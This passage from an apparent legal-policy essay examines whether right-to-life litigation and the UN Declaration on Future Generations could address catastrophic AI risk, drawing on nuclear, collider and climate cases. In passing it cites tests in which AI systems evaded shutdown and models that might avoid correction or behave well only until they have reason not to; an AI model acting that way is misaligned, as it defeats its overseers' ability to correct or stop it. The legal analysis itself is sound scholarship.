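These decisions predate General Comment 36, whose broader reading of Article 6 might help a complainant at the merits stage. But the victim requirement comes from the separate protocol on complaints, which a general comment on Article 6 cannot change. In *Bordes*, the Committee repeated that nuclear weapons were among the greatest threats to the right to life and said that the danger threatened all mankind, but it still turned the complainants away. If the Committee one day writes a general comment about AI, as some advocates hope, individuals who try to rely on it would probably be treated in much the same way.

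### The collider that might have destroyed the Earth

The complaint most like one about AI extinction concerned the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. A few critics thought the collider might create microscopic black holes that would grow and swallow the planet. One of them, a German citizen living in Zurich, asked the German courts to make Germany use its place on CERN's council to limit the machine's energy. She thought the Earth had less than five years left in the worst case.

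Germany's Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), refused to take the case, but its reasons are encouraging. It said that the greater the potential harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. For harm on an apocalyptic scale, current science must rule the event out for all practical purposes. If scientists are seriously discussing a way it could happen, or experts cannot fully exclude one, the court said the state must take suitable precautions, and must stop the dangerous activity if it is taking part in it. The judges did not object that everyone on Earth was in the same position as the complainant. They also did not make her wait for the lower courts to finish, because a final judgment was unlikely before the collider reached the energy she feared.

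She failed because she had not made a coherent case that the danger existed. The Bundesverfassungsgericht set out what such a case requires:

- The complainant has to engage with the arguments against the warning, at an adequate technical level.
- The warning cannot depend on ideas that contradict the established knowledge of the field, or on a general distrust of physics.
- Other people must be able to check the supposed chain of causes independently. It is not enough to invent one for the particular experiment.
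- The complainant cannot simply demand that the state disprove the warning.
- The size of the disaster does not excuse anyone from these requirements.

Some of the complainant's supporting ideas, such as an "atto-quasar", were unpublished and had not been worked out even in outline. The judges contrasted her complaint with earlier cases about nuclear power, where nobody disputed that radioactivity could kill and the question was whether engineers could contain it.

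The danger from AI is better established than the collider's but less so than the power station's. A complainant could cite the UN's scientific panel, laboratory tests in which AI systems evaded shutdown, and developers' own published warnings. Physicists overwhelmingly thought the collider was safe, while AI experts are divided, and some of the most worried work at the companies developing it. The pathogen risk is closer to the power station, because nobody doubts that a pandemic can kill millions. Loss of control is less well established, and a government's lawyers would point out that the later steps from an evasive laboratory model to mass death are still conjecture.

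Even a coherent warning would not have been enough to win. The German judges review only whether the government assessed the risk responsibly, and they find a breach of the duty to protect life only if the state has done nothing or its measures are wholly inadequate. Voeneky later cited the decision in support of limiting research to protect life, but the judges were at least as concerned with preventing unfounded warnings from stopping research.

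Official assessments may not deserve so much trust. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson traced how CERN's safety assurances grew stronger as they moved up the organization. Two physicists wrote that there was "no risk of any significance". A safety group changed this to "no conceivable danger", and then CERN's policy committee wrote that the evidence excluded any possibility of danger. Although the collider has not destroyed the Earth, a court that relies on the last document in such a chain may be relying on more certainty than the scientists expressed.

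Critics of the collider fared even worse elsewhere. In August 2008 the European Court of Human Rights refused to order a halt, in a short e-mail that gave no reasons. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported that the Court had yet to decide whether the experiment violated the right to life. A Swiss suit failed because CERN has immunity there. A judge in Hawaii dismissed another suit because the United States played too small a part in the project. An appeal failed in 2010, partly because a speculative fear of future harm did not count as an injury. The blog post *Collider blues* (2009) reported that the critics announced a human rights complaint to the UN in Geneva in October 2009, but no decision on it seems to have been published.

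During these suits, John Ellis, a CERN physicist, told colleagues that the best way to end the argument was "to get the LHC working". *The Black Hole Case* points out that this would have proved little, since in the feared scenario a black hole could grow unnoticed inside the Earth for years. An AI company could similarly point to a model that had been on sale for six months without incident. That record would be better evidence against the fear that customers will misuse the model than against the fear that the model will behave well only until it has a reason not to.

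### Climate change

Climate complainants have got further, though not mainly through the right to life.

New Zealand deported Ioane Teitiota home to Kiribati, a low-lying Pacific state, in 2015. He said that the rising sea was contaminating the fresh water there and causing violent disputes over the remaining land. In *Ioane Teitiota v. New Zealand* (2020), the UN Human Rights Committee accepted that he faced a real enough risk for his complaint to be admissible, but rejected it on the merits. According to the Climate Litigation Database's summary, it did so because New Zealand's assessment was not clearly arbitrary, a manifest error or a denial of justice. Kiribati might become uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years, but the Committee thought this left time for Kiribati, with help from other countries, to protect its people or move them.

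Even so, the decision gave later complainants arguments they could use. Scoop's *Historic case opens door to climate change asylum* (2020), a UN press release, stressed that countries may not deport people to places where climate conditions violate the right to life. The Committee also accepted that conditions in a country could become incompatible with that right before the sea submerged it.

Two Committee members, Duncan Laki Muhumuza and Vasilka Sancin, dissented. Muhumuza thought it made no sense to wait for large numbers of deaths before accepting that the risk was serious enough. Sancin, who later introduced the *Agora* papers on AI and the right to life, was not satisfied that Teitiota would have safe drinking water.

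The majority's point about time would be weaker against an AI complaint. Kiribati can build sea walls or buy land elsewhere, and the sea rises slowly enough for people to watch it. Nobody can move away from a loss of control over AI, and nobody knows how much warning there would be. But a government could say that it intends to pass a law and that ten years is plenty of time to do so.

In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), a group of Torres Strait Islanders complained that Australia had failed to protect their islands from flooding. The UN Human Rights Committee accepted that they were victims, because they depended on particular low-lying places and had little ability to adapt. It found that Australia's delay over measures such as sea walls had violated their rights to home and family life and to their culture as a minority. It did not find a breach of the right to life (Article 6), because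 the islanders had not shown that they themselves faced a foreseeable threat to their lives. Several members, including Sancin and Muhumuza, disagreed with that finding. The islanders won their other claims by showing existing harm to graves, gardens and fishing grounds, and a person worried about extinction caused by AI has no similar harm to show a committee.

In *Sacchi v. Argentina* and its companion cases, sixteen children, including Greta Thunberg, complained to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child that Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey were not cutting emissions fast enough. They chose these countries because all five were large emitters that had accepted the committee's complaints procedure, which the United States and China had not. In 2021 the committee agreed that a state could owe duties to children abroad if it controlled the source of the emissions and could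 foresee the harm. It also accepted the children as victims. But it rejected all five complaints because the children had not first gone to court in any of those countries. The children had argued that doing so would be slow and hopeless, and the committee answered that doubts about a remedy do not excuse people from trying it.

On 9 April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights decided two climate cases that AI advocates would need to read together. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland*, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four of its members complained about heatwaves. The Court held that the four women did not qualify as victims, because an individual had to be intensely exposed to climate change and have a pressing need for protection. It meant this test to be especially hard to meet. But it allowed the association to complain on its members' behalf, and found that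 Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by failing to put adequate climate rules in place. It saw no need to decide whether the right to life also applied.

An association could bring the case if it was lawfully established, existed to defend people against the threat, and could genuinely represent those affected. Its members did not each have to meet the victim requirement, which the four women had failed to meet. Plenty of organisations concerned with AI could satisfy the first two conditions, but the exception may not extend to them. The Court based it on special features of climate change, including an established scientific consensus and the burden that today's emissions place on later generations. AI advocates can claim a similar burden on later generations, but not yet a scientific consensus.

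In the other case, *Duarte Agostinho v. Portugal and 32 others*, six young people from Portugal complained against 33 governments. They argued that a state should answer to anyone whose rights it controls through its emissions. The Court rejected this argument because it would have made European governments answerable to people practically anywhere in the world. It therefore dismissed the complaints against the 32 states other than Portugal, since the six lived in Portugal and were not within those states' jurisdiction. It dismissed the complaint against Portugal because the six had not gone to the Portuguese courts first.

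The outcome of a complaint about the farmer in Kenya whom an AI system might kill would depend on which body heard it. The Committee on the Rights of the Child might accept a complaint from the farmer's daughter against the country where the developer is based, but the European Court almost certainly would not. The UN Human Rights Committee leans towards accepting such complaints. In a decision published in 2021 about a shipwreck that killed more than 200 people, it held that Italy had owed a duty to people drowning outside its waters because Italian officials had taken distress calls from their boat and could foresee the consequences of delay. However, a regulator in San Francisco has no such direct contact with a farm in Kenya.

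### Rulings since 2025

The most helpful recent ruling for someone bringing a complaint about AI risk is *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy*, from January 2025. For decades, criminal groups had dumped, buried and burned waste in a part of Campania, in southern Italy, where about 2.9 million people lived. The European Court found that Italy had violated the right to life. The residents did not have to prove that the waste had caused any particular person's illness. The Court accepted that the risk was imminent even though it had existed for years, and it said the state had a duty to protect people even though the exact effects on their health were uncertain.

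That is close to how advocates want courts to treat uncertainty. The case differs from *Bordes* mainly because Italian officials and parliamentary inquiries had already documented the pollution and studies had found raised cancer rates, so the uncertainty was about who would fall ill and why. The Court also denied standing to the associations that had joined the case, declining to extend the exception it had made for climate change. This is a bad sign for an AI safety organisation that hopes to rely on *KlimaSeniorinnen*.

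In *Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway*, in October 2025, the Court considered licences to look for oil in the Barents Sea. It again accepted complaints about climate change from associations but not from individuals. It found no violation, but it said that before approving such a project, a state must properly assess its climate effects, in good faith and using the best available science. If the Court ever applied that rule to AI, a government could not approve a dangerous system before studying it. The rule would be awkward to apply, though, because the drilling needed a licence from Norway, and most countries don't require one for an AI model. A complainant would first have to persuade the judges that the state should have required permission.

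In July 2025, Germany's Constitutional Court accepted that Germany could owe a duty to protect people abroad if there was a sufficient connection to German state power and a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. The case came from relatives of people killed by a US drone strike in Yemen, who complained that Germany let the United States relay drone data through the American base at Ramstein. The court found no serious danger of systematic violations and rejected the complaint. That condition would be hard to meet for AI, because no treaty specifically forbids a company from building a system it cannot control.

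### Which governments individuals can complain about

The table shows where an individual could take a complaint about the right to life after trying the courts at home.

| State | UN Human Rights Committee | Regional body |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which can only recommend |
| China | No | None |
| United Kingdom | No | European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments are binding |
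| France | Yes | European Court of Human Rights |
| Netherlands | Yes | European Court of Human Rights |
| South Korea | Yes | None |
| Canada | Yes | Inter-American Commission on Human Rights |

The United States and the United Kingdom have both ratified the ICCPR, but neither has joined its complaints protocol. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, are the hardest to bring complaints against. The Inter-American Commission can consider a petition against the United States under a 1948 declaration that protects the right to life, but the American government does not consider the declaration binding.

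The United Kingdom is the most interesting entry, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and the European Court can order the British government to pay compensation. The Netherlands is in the table because ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced AI chips, and South Korea because Samsung and SK Hynix make the memory used with those chips. Someone could argue that the Dutch and South Korean governments must restrict sales to reckless developers. But the chain from a Dutch export licence to a death would be much longer than the one from a missile base to a Soviet warhead, which the Committee did not accept in *E.W.*

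### An AI complaint against the United Kingdom

Suppose a nurse in Manchester and an association with 5,000 members complain about a model that a London developer is about to release. The developer says it cannot rule out that the model would help a novice make a pandemic virus or act to avoid correction. A public institute has tested the model, but no official has the power to stop the release.

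Complainants would have to start in the British courts, which can hear claims under the European Convention on Human Rights. The complaints by the children in *Sacchi* and the young people in *Duarte Agostinho* failed because they skipped this step, which is the only obstacle that complainants can remove themselves. However, the Dutch citizens in *E.W.* spent more than three years in their own courts, and the UN Committee rejected their complaint almost nine years after the government had agreed to take the missiles. An AI model might be obsolete before its case reached Strasbourg, so the complaint should be about the lack of a law rather than one model.

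Jurisdiction would be easy to establish, because the nurse and the members live in the United Kingdom. Foreseeability would be fairly easy too. Druzin and colleagues quote Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, telling the UN General Assembly in 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

The nurse would probably not qualify as a victim. She could argue that she would be among the first exposed to a new virus, which is a stronger argument than most people have, but the four Swiss women failed even with medical evidence about heatwaves that had already happened. She would be no more exposed than anyone else to a loss of control over AI. Because extinction would affect everyone equally, it is especially hard for any one person to qualify as a victim of it. The same difficulty applies, to a lesser degree, to other dangers that are spread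 widely across humanity.

The association would then have to persuade the Court to extend its climate exception. The association's best argument is that otherwise nobody could bring the case. The judges could reply that they had already refused to extend the exception to pollution in Campania, that AI experts do not agree on the danger of AI as climate scientists do on that of climate change, and that Parliament is the right place for this debate.

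If the complaint got past that, it would still face problems of imminence and contested science. The European Court looks for a threat to life that is serious, genuine, possible to establish and reasonably close in time. The association should therefore begin with the virus, using test results to show what the model can do, and leave loss of control for later in the argument. It should also limit what it asks for. A demand that officials must be able to inspect a model before release fits what the Court said about Norway, while a demand to stop AI development would invite the judges to defer to the government. The government would cite its testing institute as evidence that it had acted. The Court would still most likely find the complaint inadmissible.

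A national constitutional court might be more generous. In a 2021 climate case, Germany's Constitutional Court said that people can be individually affected even when very many others are affected in the same way. It then held that the country's climate law left too much of the burden to the years after 2030 and so endangered the complainants' future freedom. The complainants were alive and could expect to live through those years, so nobody had to represent people not yet born. A complainant might adapt this argument to loss of control over AI, which could take away people's freedom without killing them. A court would have to be bold to accept it, because the German judges could base their calculations on a carbon budget, and AI risk has no equivalent.

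### How far the old cases are a guide

These cases are a good guide to how a committee would reject an AI complaint now. The UN Human Rights Committee has defined who counts as a victim in almost the same words for over thirty years, and the European Court clearly stated its position on jurisdiction in 2024. The cases are little help in predicting what would happen to a complaint that was found admissible, because none of the nuclear or collider complaints reached the merits. The nuclear decisions may also make an AI complaint's prospects look worse than they are, because those complainants were challenging their countries' defence policy, where judges are especially reluctant to interfere. An AI complaint could ask for something closer to the ordinary inspection of a private company, though that difference will shrink if governments come to treat advanced AI as a military asset.

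A disaster would do the most to strengthen a complaint about AI. If an AI-assisted attack killed 200 people, their relatives would clearly be victims, nobody could dismiss the danger as conjecture, and the developer's earlier warnings would show what the government should have known. The families at the Istanbul rubbish tip won their case on similar grounds. Such a complaint could help prevent a second attack, but it would come too late to prevent extinction because it could only be brought after people had died.

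Some procedures require neither a victim nor a prior judgment from a national court. Anti-nuclear groups have made their right-to-life argument in one of these, the Human Rights Council's periodic review of the Netherlands. China and the United States also undergo this review, although the United States did not attend its own in November 2025. The General Assembly can also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, as it did about climate change. An opinion on AI would not bind anyone, and the judges could give an unwelcome answer. When the General Assembly asked about nuclear weapons, the Court declined in 1996 to say that using them would be unlawful in every circumstance. The Dutch Supreme Court later cited that opinion when it ruled against the complainants in *Aalbersberg*.

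## What the Declaration on Future Generations says and how it was negotiated

Nobody can bring a complaint under the Declaration on Future Generations. Advocates therefore don't have to be victims to rely on it, but they can only use it to remind governments of what they agreed to. Governments agreed to little that concerns AI. The Declaration does not mention artificial intelligence, extinction or human control, and its only pledge about dangerous technology is part of one sentence.

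### What governments agreed to

The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) defines future generations as people who are not yet alive but "will inherit this planet". The definition leaves out children who are already alive and sets no limit on how far ahead governments should look. The UN System Chief Executives Board (2024), which brings together the heads of UN agencies, had used almost the same definition and noted that the number of people it covers is possibly infinite.

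The Declaration has a preamble, 10 guiding principles, 13 commitments and 9 actions. The principles are general statements about subjects such as peace, poverty and the environment. The actions are mostly methods for carrying out the commitments, such as better statistics and foresight (systematic planning for several possible futures).

The Declaration mentions technology in one principle and one commitment. The principle calls for the "responsible and ethical use" of science and technology, mainly to close the gap between countries that have digital technology and countries that lack it. In the commitment, governments pledge to "harness the benefits" of new technologies and "mitigate the associated risks" through governance "at all levels". In the same sentence, they pledge to promote the transfer of technology, so a government could cite the commitment as a reason to restrict a powerful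 AI model or to share one.

One of the actions is more useful to someone worried about AI, because in it governments say they will invest in preparing for "future global shocks" and use planning and foresight to avoid risks.

What governments promise to safeguard is the "needs and interests" of future generations. The phrase appears 11 times:

- **Preamble (four times).** Many legal systems, cultures and religions already seek to safeguard these needs and interests. Present generations should act responsibly towards them. Governments should talk to children and young people in order to safeguard them. Peace, development, human rights and the rule of law are the best way to do so.
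- **Principles (once).** Governments should meet today's demands in a way that safeguards them.
- **Commitments (once).** Governments should take them into account when responding to population trends.
- **Actions (five times).** Governments have the main responsibility for them. Ministries should coordinate policies that safeguard them. Governments should work with scientists, companies and civil society for the same purpose. The UN should help states that ask for help with them, and a later meeting should hear what states have done.

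So the phrase appears in only one commitment, which is about population. The pledge on technology does not mention future generations at all.

The Declaration refers to the rights of everyone in general, of women and girls, and of Indigenous Peoples, but not to the rights of future generations. It comes closest in a pledge to protect the right to health so as to promote well-being "for present and future generations". It does not mention the right to life. Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations* wrongly reported that governments had acknowledged the need to consider the *rights* of future generations, which they had carefully avoided doing.

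### Five versions

Two ambassadors, from the Netherlands and Jamaica, ran the negotiations as "co-facilitators". They published a first draft in March 2024 and three revisions before the final text in September. None of the five versions contains the words "existential", "catastrophic" or "irreversible", and "technology" or "technologies" appears four times in each. The versions differ in the wording around technology and in what governments were willing to say future people have.

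| Version | What future generations have | Kind of technology wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, March | Rights to thrive and to health | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" |
| Revision 1, May | An "ability" to thrive, and the same right to health as others | "Safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" |
| Revision 2, July | An "opportunity" to thrive, and a right to health | The same, marked as a placeholder |
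| Revision 3, August | An "opportunity" to thrive | "Responsible and ethical use" |
| Final text, September | An "opportunity" to thrive | "Responsible and ethical use" |

The United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* would also have committed governments to fulfilling the "needs, interests and rights" of future generations. Two months later, the United Nations' *REV1 Declaration on Future Generations* dropped the word "rights" from that phrase. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, the co-facilitators explained that they had moved the text towards phrases common in the UN system and areas of clear consensus. This implies that the old wording lacked consensus, but does not show who objected to it.

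Two smaller changes matter for legal arguments. The zero draft described the challenges facing the world as "more foreseeable than in the past". Advocates could have quoted that phrase to support the right-to-life argument, which depends on what a state could foresee, but it was removed in May. In July, the United Nations' *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations* replaced governments' "obligations" to future generations with a "pledge".

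The new wording on technology in the United Nations' *REV3 Declaration on Future Generations* is also worse for this purpose, because "safe" describes the technology itself, while "responsible use" describes the person using it. Responsible use would prevent someone from designing a pathogen with AI, but it would do little about a system that nobody can control, which could be dangerous even if everyone used it responsibly. The same revision replaced governance "at the global and regional levels" with governance "at all levels", so a government can more easily claim that its national rules are enough.

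Nuclear weapons are the only technology capable of mass killing mentioned in any version of the Declaration. Revision 3 included the aim of a world without them. The co-facilitators strengthened this wording in early September, but it is absent from the final text. According to *Declaration on Future Generations* (Surasky, 2024), the co-facilitators had reported that one delegation, which they did not name, still had concerns about the paragraph, and had warned that the wording might change to match the Pact for the Future. The Pact kept strong language against nuclear war, so the deletion does not show that governments refused to discuss the subject.

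### What advocates wanted

In January 2023 four academics and policy experts proposed a short Declaration on four themes: a sustainable planet, emerging technology, existential risks and long-term development (Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2023, *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations*). They wanted it to cover dangers that are unlikely or not yet known, and they counted powerful AI "not aligned with human values" among the most worrying. One of the four was Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a well-known book on existential risk.

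They also warned drafters not to string together "parochial interests and pet issues". The final Declaration has passages on physical education, family-oriented policies and the return of museum pieces, but none on existential risk.

Governments adopted some of their proposals in weaker form. The declaration defines future generations as people not yet born, endorses foresight and acknowledges that new technologies carry risks. Hale and colleagues had wanted a permanent forum and a reaffirmation of the principles once per generation, but governments agreed to one review meeting.

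UN officials and diplomats had come a little closer to what advocates wanted. A policy brief the UN published for Secretary-General António Guterres referred to preserving future generations' ability to "enjoy all human rights". In June 2023, the co-facilitators' *Issues Paper on the Intergovernmental Process for the Declaration on Future Generations* referred to the "survival and prosperity of generations to come", though they had the environment in mind. Neither phrase is in the final text.

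An advocate who needs stronger words can find them in other UN documents. In the opening paragraphs of the Pact for the Future, governments said they were confronted by "rising catastrophic and existential risks", although they did not mention AI there. Hale and colleagues also quoted a 1997 UNESCO declaration on responsibilities towards future generations, in which member states said that present generations should strive for the "maintenance and perpetuation of humankind" and that scientific and technological progress should not compromise the preservation of the human species. The UNESCO declaration is nearly 30 years old and no more binding than the 2024 Declaration, but its wording is much closer to what people who worry about AI want to say.

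### Who objected, and to what

On 13 August 2024 the co-facilitators put Revision 3 under a "silence procedure", under which a text counts as agreed unless someone objects before a deadline. Several governments objected. *Broken Silence* (Surasky, 2024) names the United Kingdom, the United States, Russia and several members of the G77, a large group of developing countries. This list may be unreliable, because the same post wrongly describes the United Kingdom as one of the co-facilitators. The co-facilitators' own letter mentioned only "some delegations and one group".

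Governments objected to 11 of the 13 commitments, including the pledge on technology. They also objected to the principle on technology and the action on global shocks. All three passages went into the final text unchanged. Surasky gives no reason for these objections, which could have come from a country that wanted less regulation or from one that wanted more access to technology.

Other disputes were long-standing, and the reasons for them are clearer. Developing countries wanted to include the principle that richer countries should carry more of the burden of climate action. A promise to remedy "past tragedies" raised the question of reparations for colonialism. Governments also disagreed about migration, the meaning of "family", and whether wider access to medicines would weaken patents. Surasky concluded that the main obstacles had little to do with the needs of people who do not yet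 exist. *Back to the Future?*, an early legal commentary on the Pact, likewise found that the main division was between North and South, not East and West.

This suggests that a paragraph on catastrophic AI risk would not have met organised opposition in 2024. But many governments in the negotiations cared more about other issues, and developing countries might well have asked for more technology transfer in return for accepting it.

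Russia objected to the whole Pact. On 22 September, backed by Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria, it proposed an amendment, arguing that many of the Pact's subjects were domestic matters in which the UN should not intervene. The General Assembly voted not to consider the amendment and adopted the Pact and its annexes.

### An envoy on hold and a meeting in 2028

Negotiators also weakened the follow-up. The zero draft listed four options, which governments could have combined. In *Feedback on the Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), campaigners asked governments to commit to all four.

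| | Zero draft | Final text | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special Envoy for Future Generations | "Encourage" the Secretary-General to appoint one | "Take note" of his proposal to appoint one | On hold and unfunded |
| High-level meeting | Annual forum or meeting, with regular reviews of the Declaration | One meeting in the Assembly session that opens in September 2028 | Still planned |
| Report by the Secretary-General | Every year | One, for that meeting | Not yet due |
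| Regular item on the Assembly's agenda | Included | Dropped | None |

The UN came close to appointing the envoy. In October 2024, according to Tilbury's *Future Generations in Global Governance* (2026), a senior UN official said that the Secretary-General intended to make the appointment "in the coming weeks". In June 2025 the UN's budget committee declined to fund the post. The job description was ready by July, but the UN's official progress tracker, *Paragraph 32(a)*, cites the organization's finances and reforms as reasons for the delay. In *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, the think tank SOIF proposed paying for the post with philanthropic money. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will probably make the decision.

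Less visible work continues. Tilbury, a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, reports that Jamaica and the Netherlands have formed a Group of Friends of Future Generations, and that the UN planned a network of staff in its agencies to promote long-term thinking. Either the group or the network could help get AI into the Secretary-General's report for 2028.

But officials who apply the Declaration tend to focus on more familiar problems. The European Commission presented its March 2026 strategy on intergenerational fairness as a contribution to the Pact, and much of it is about education, jobs, housing and health care, which matter most to young people who are already alive. Even specialists who connect the Declaration to AI may not have loss of control in mind. *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, by Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo, lists biased algorithms,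 economic disruption, cyber threats and weapons.

### Interests instead of rights

Independent experts have made the claim that governments deleted. In February 2023 a group of human rights lawyers and scholars adopted the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations. The Principles define future generations much as governments later did, but conclude that these people have human rights and that states already have duties towards them. One argument is that human rights treaties do not limit rights to people living now. The Principles are an expert interpretation of the law, and no government negotiated them.

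Some politicians agree. In a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, Cegonho called on European states to reaffirm the importance of respecting "the rights of future generations". However, the assembly's members are parliamentarians and do not speak for their governments.

Governments seldom explain in public why they avoid saying that future generations have rights, but some of the reasons are easy to guess. If future generations had rights, a court might allow a charity to sue on their behalf over emissions, public debt or nuclear waste. Recognising only their interests is safer for a government, because officials can decide that present needs outweigh them. Talk of rights before birth also quickly raises the issue of abortion. The Maastricht Principles state that they do not recognise any rights of embryos or foetuses.

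Legal doctrine gives governments a more respectable reason to accept duties to future generations without recognizing matching rights. *Human rights and climate risks for future generations* (Herrler, 2022) points out that Germany's Constitutional Court, in its 2021 climate ruling, held that unborn people and future generations do not have individual rights that anyone could claim in court. The court still accepted that the state could have a duty to protect them. Governments endorsed roughly the same position in the Declaration, except that the German duty is law.

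The UN Human Rights Committee could have settled the question in *E.H.P. v. Canada* (1982). A state-owned company had dumped radioactive waste in Port Hope, Ontario, and about 200,000 tons remained there. The chair of a local environmental group complained that the waste threatened the right to life. She acted for herself, 129 residents who had authorised her, and the town's "present and future generations".

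The Committee said it did not need to decide whether anyone could complain for future generations, because it accepted that she could complain for herself and the residents. It treated her reference to future generations as an "expression of concern" that showed how important the matter was. It agreed that the case raised serious issues about the duty to protect life, but found the complaint inadmissible because she had not first tried the Canadian courts.

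The case was about as favorable as a test case for future generations could be, since the waste was in a known place and would stay radioactive for many centuries. A complaint about AI would be harder to link to particular people. Advocates who have living complainants can also mention future generations without harming their case, but so far doing so has added emphasis but no legal force.

### Can someone who does not exist have a claim?

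These rights also raise a philosophical problem. People who do not yet exist cannot be hungry, frightened or dead, so it is odd to say that they have a right to anything now.

Herrler answers that a duty can exist before anyone has the right it protects. People have human rights from birth, whoever they turn out to be. Suppose a company buries leaking drums of chemicals in 2026, and they poison a child born in 2040. The company has violated the child's rights, even though the child did not exist when it buried the drums. Herrler quotes the philosopher Derek Bell, who observed that all duties based on human rights work this way, because actions come before their effects.

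Derek Parfit described a more difficult version of the problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm. If that person's parents had met a year later, or conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A major policy changes so many lives that, after a few generations, it changes who is born.

Suppose governments choose to develop AI fast rather than slowly and under close supervision. A century later, people live under AI systems that they cannot correct or replace, but their lives are comfortable enough to be worth living. Almost none of these people would have been born if governments had gone slowly, so the choice has not made them worse off, and it is hard to say whom it harmed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

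The best reply in defence of rights is that they set a minimum, which can be applied without comparing a person's life to some other life. If everyone is entitled to a say in how they are governed, then a state that helps create a world where people have no say wrongs whoever is born into it, even if they would not otherwise have existed. This fits Herrler's view that people have rights regardless of their identity. The reply works well for a permanent loss of control, and less well for a choice that leaves people above the minimum but much poorer than others would have been.

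Parfit preferred to say that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone in particular. If the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those people have worse lives than the people who would otherwise have lived. This explains what is wrong with the fast option in the example, but it gives nobody a personal claim. This view suits the language of the Declaration, because governments promised to consider whichever generations come next, not specific individuals.

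Governments defined future generations as those who "will inherit this planet". Read literally, this would let a government that caused human extinction say that it had wronged no future generation, because nobody would inherit the planet and there would be no future people whose needs or interests it had failed to safeguard. Herrler assumes that people with rights will be alive in the future and accepts that existential risks challenge this assumption. He answers that such risks threaten the conditions people need to exercise their rights, not their status as rights-holders. This is a reasonable answer for a ruined climate, but it doesn't address a future in which nobody is born.

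One way to avoid this problem is to start with living people. Extinction would kill them too, and human rights cover that. They would also lose more than their lives. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what people do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, depends on expecting others to live after them. In an essay on nuclear war that Herrler discusses, Michael Sandel wrote that extinction would mean "the loss of the world" as well as the loss of lives, and that the language of individual rights could not express that additional loss.

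Hale and colleagues argued more directly that a declaration should not assume that future generations will get the chance to live, and that present generations have a responsibility to make sure they do. This makes the survival of humanity a goal in itself, as UNESCO's members did in 1997. It is the simplest answer for an advocate, who does not have to show that people who will never exist are victims. It does require people to accept that it would be bad if later generations never came into being. Some philosophers deny that, though they can still agree that killing everyone alive would be terrible.

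The puzzle applies only to complete extinction. If people survived an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI, their descendants would have to live with the results. A government deciding whether to allow a dangerous project cannot know in advance whether a disaster would leave survivors.

### What an advocate can fairly quote

An advocate might like to tell a UN meeting that AI beyond human control could deprive future generations of their lives and choices, and that governments promised to protect those generations before letting companies build it. Using only what is in the Declaration, the advocate would have to say something like this:

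Governments pledged to mitigate the risks of new and emerging technologies through effective governance at all levels. They also promised to use foresight to prepare for global shocks and to safeguard the needs and interests of future generations.

This version no longer mentions AI, human control, death or companies. It also omits the word "before", so it no longer suggests that governments must act before a company releases a dangerous system. Nor does it convey permanence, because people usually recover from a "shock". A minister who wanted to speed up AI development could comfortably deliver the whole statement.

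It is better to use the Declaration only for the promise, and to take the danger from somewhere else:

> In the Pact for the Future, governments recognised "catastrophic and existential risks". In the Declaration annexed to it, they pledged to mitigate the risks of new technologies and to act responsibly towards future generations. The UN's scientific panel has found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI. Governments should therefore require independent tests before companies release such AI.

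Governments or the panel said everything before the last sentence, which is the advocate's own conclusion. A government can reject that conclusion without contradicting anything it agreed to in 2024.

Even the promise is weaker than it looks, because the Assembly adopted the Pact without a vote. This shows that most governments could accept the package as a whole, but not that they all supported each phrase or understood it in the same way. Russia's deputy foreign minister said the next day that the documents "do not impose any obligations on the Russian Federation" where there had been no consensus, according to Africanews' *Russia declines to support UN's Pact for the Future* (2024). Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced his country's dissent that week. In March 2025 the United States rejected the 2030 Agenda, the UN's development plan, which governments had reaffirmed in the Declaration's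 preamble.

The Declaration is also poor evidence of customary law, because governments had the word "obligations" in front of them and replaced it with "pledge".

The phrase "rights of future generations" was in the zero draft but is not in the final text, so at least some governments probably did not want it. The word "existential" was never in a draft, so no government had to accept or reject it there. Governments did accept the word in the Pact, but whether they would apply it to AI is an open question. An advocate could test this at the 2028 meeting by persuading one friendly government to propose a paragraph on loss of control and seeing who objects.

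## What changes in meaning when catastrophic risk becomes a rights claim

Diplomats who proposed a paragraph on loss of control at the 2028 meeting would have to decide whether to describe it as a risk or as a rights violation. A statement of risk describes a harm and its probability, while a rights claim involves a person who can demand protection and a state that must provide it. An advocate who makes a rights claim can still talk about deaths and can also hold a state responsible for preventing them, but can easily leave out the probability, the number of people in danger, and any harm other than death.

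### A failing dam and a small chance of extinction

Suppose a government learns of two dangers and can deal with only one. A failing dam is certain to kill 5,000 people in the town below. An AI project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth.

Expected-value reasoning multiplies each harm by its probability. The dam would cause 5,000 expected deaths and the AI project 8 million, so the AI project is 1,600 times worse. Even a weak remedy for the AI risk would be worth funding. Inspectors who removed only 1% of that risk would prevent 80,000 expected deaths, 16 times as many as the engineers who repaired the dam.

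A foreseeability test gives the opposite ranking. The government knows who lives in the town and what will kill them. Druzin and colleagues cite *Kolyadenko v. Russia*, in which the European Court of Human Rights applied the duty to protect life to a reservoir close to people's homes. The AI project will most likely kill nobody, so the government's lawyers could argue that the risk is not "real and immediate" and creates no duty.

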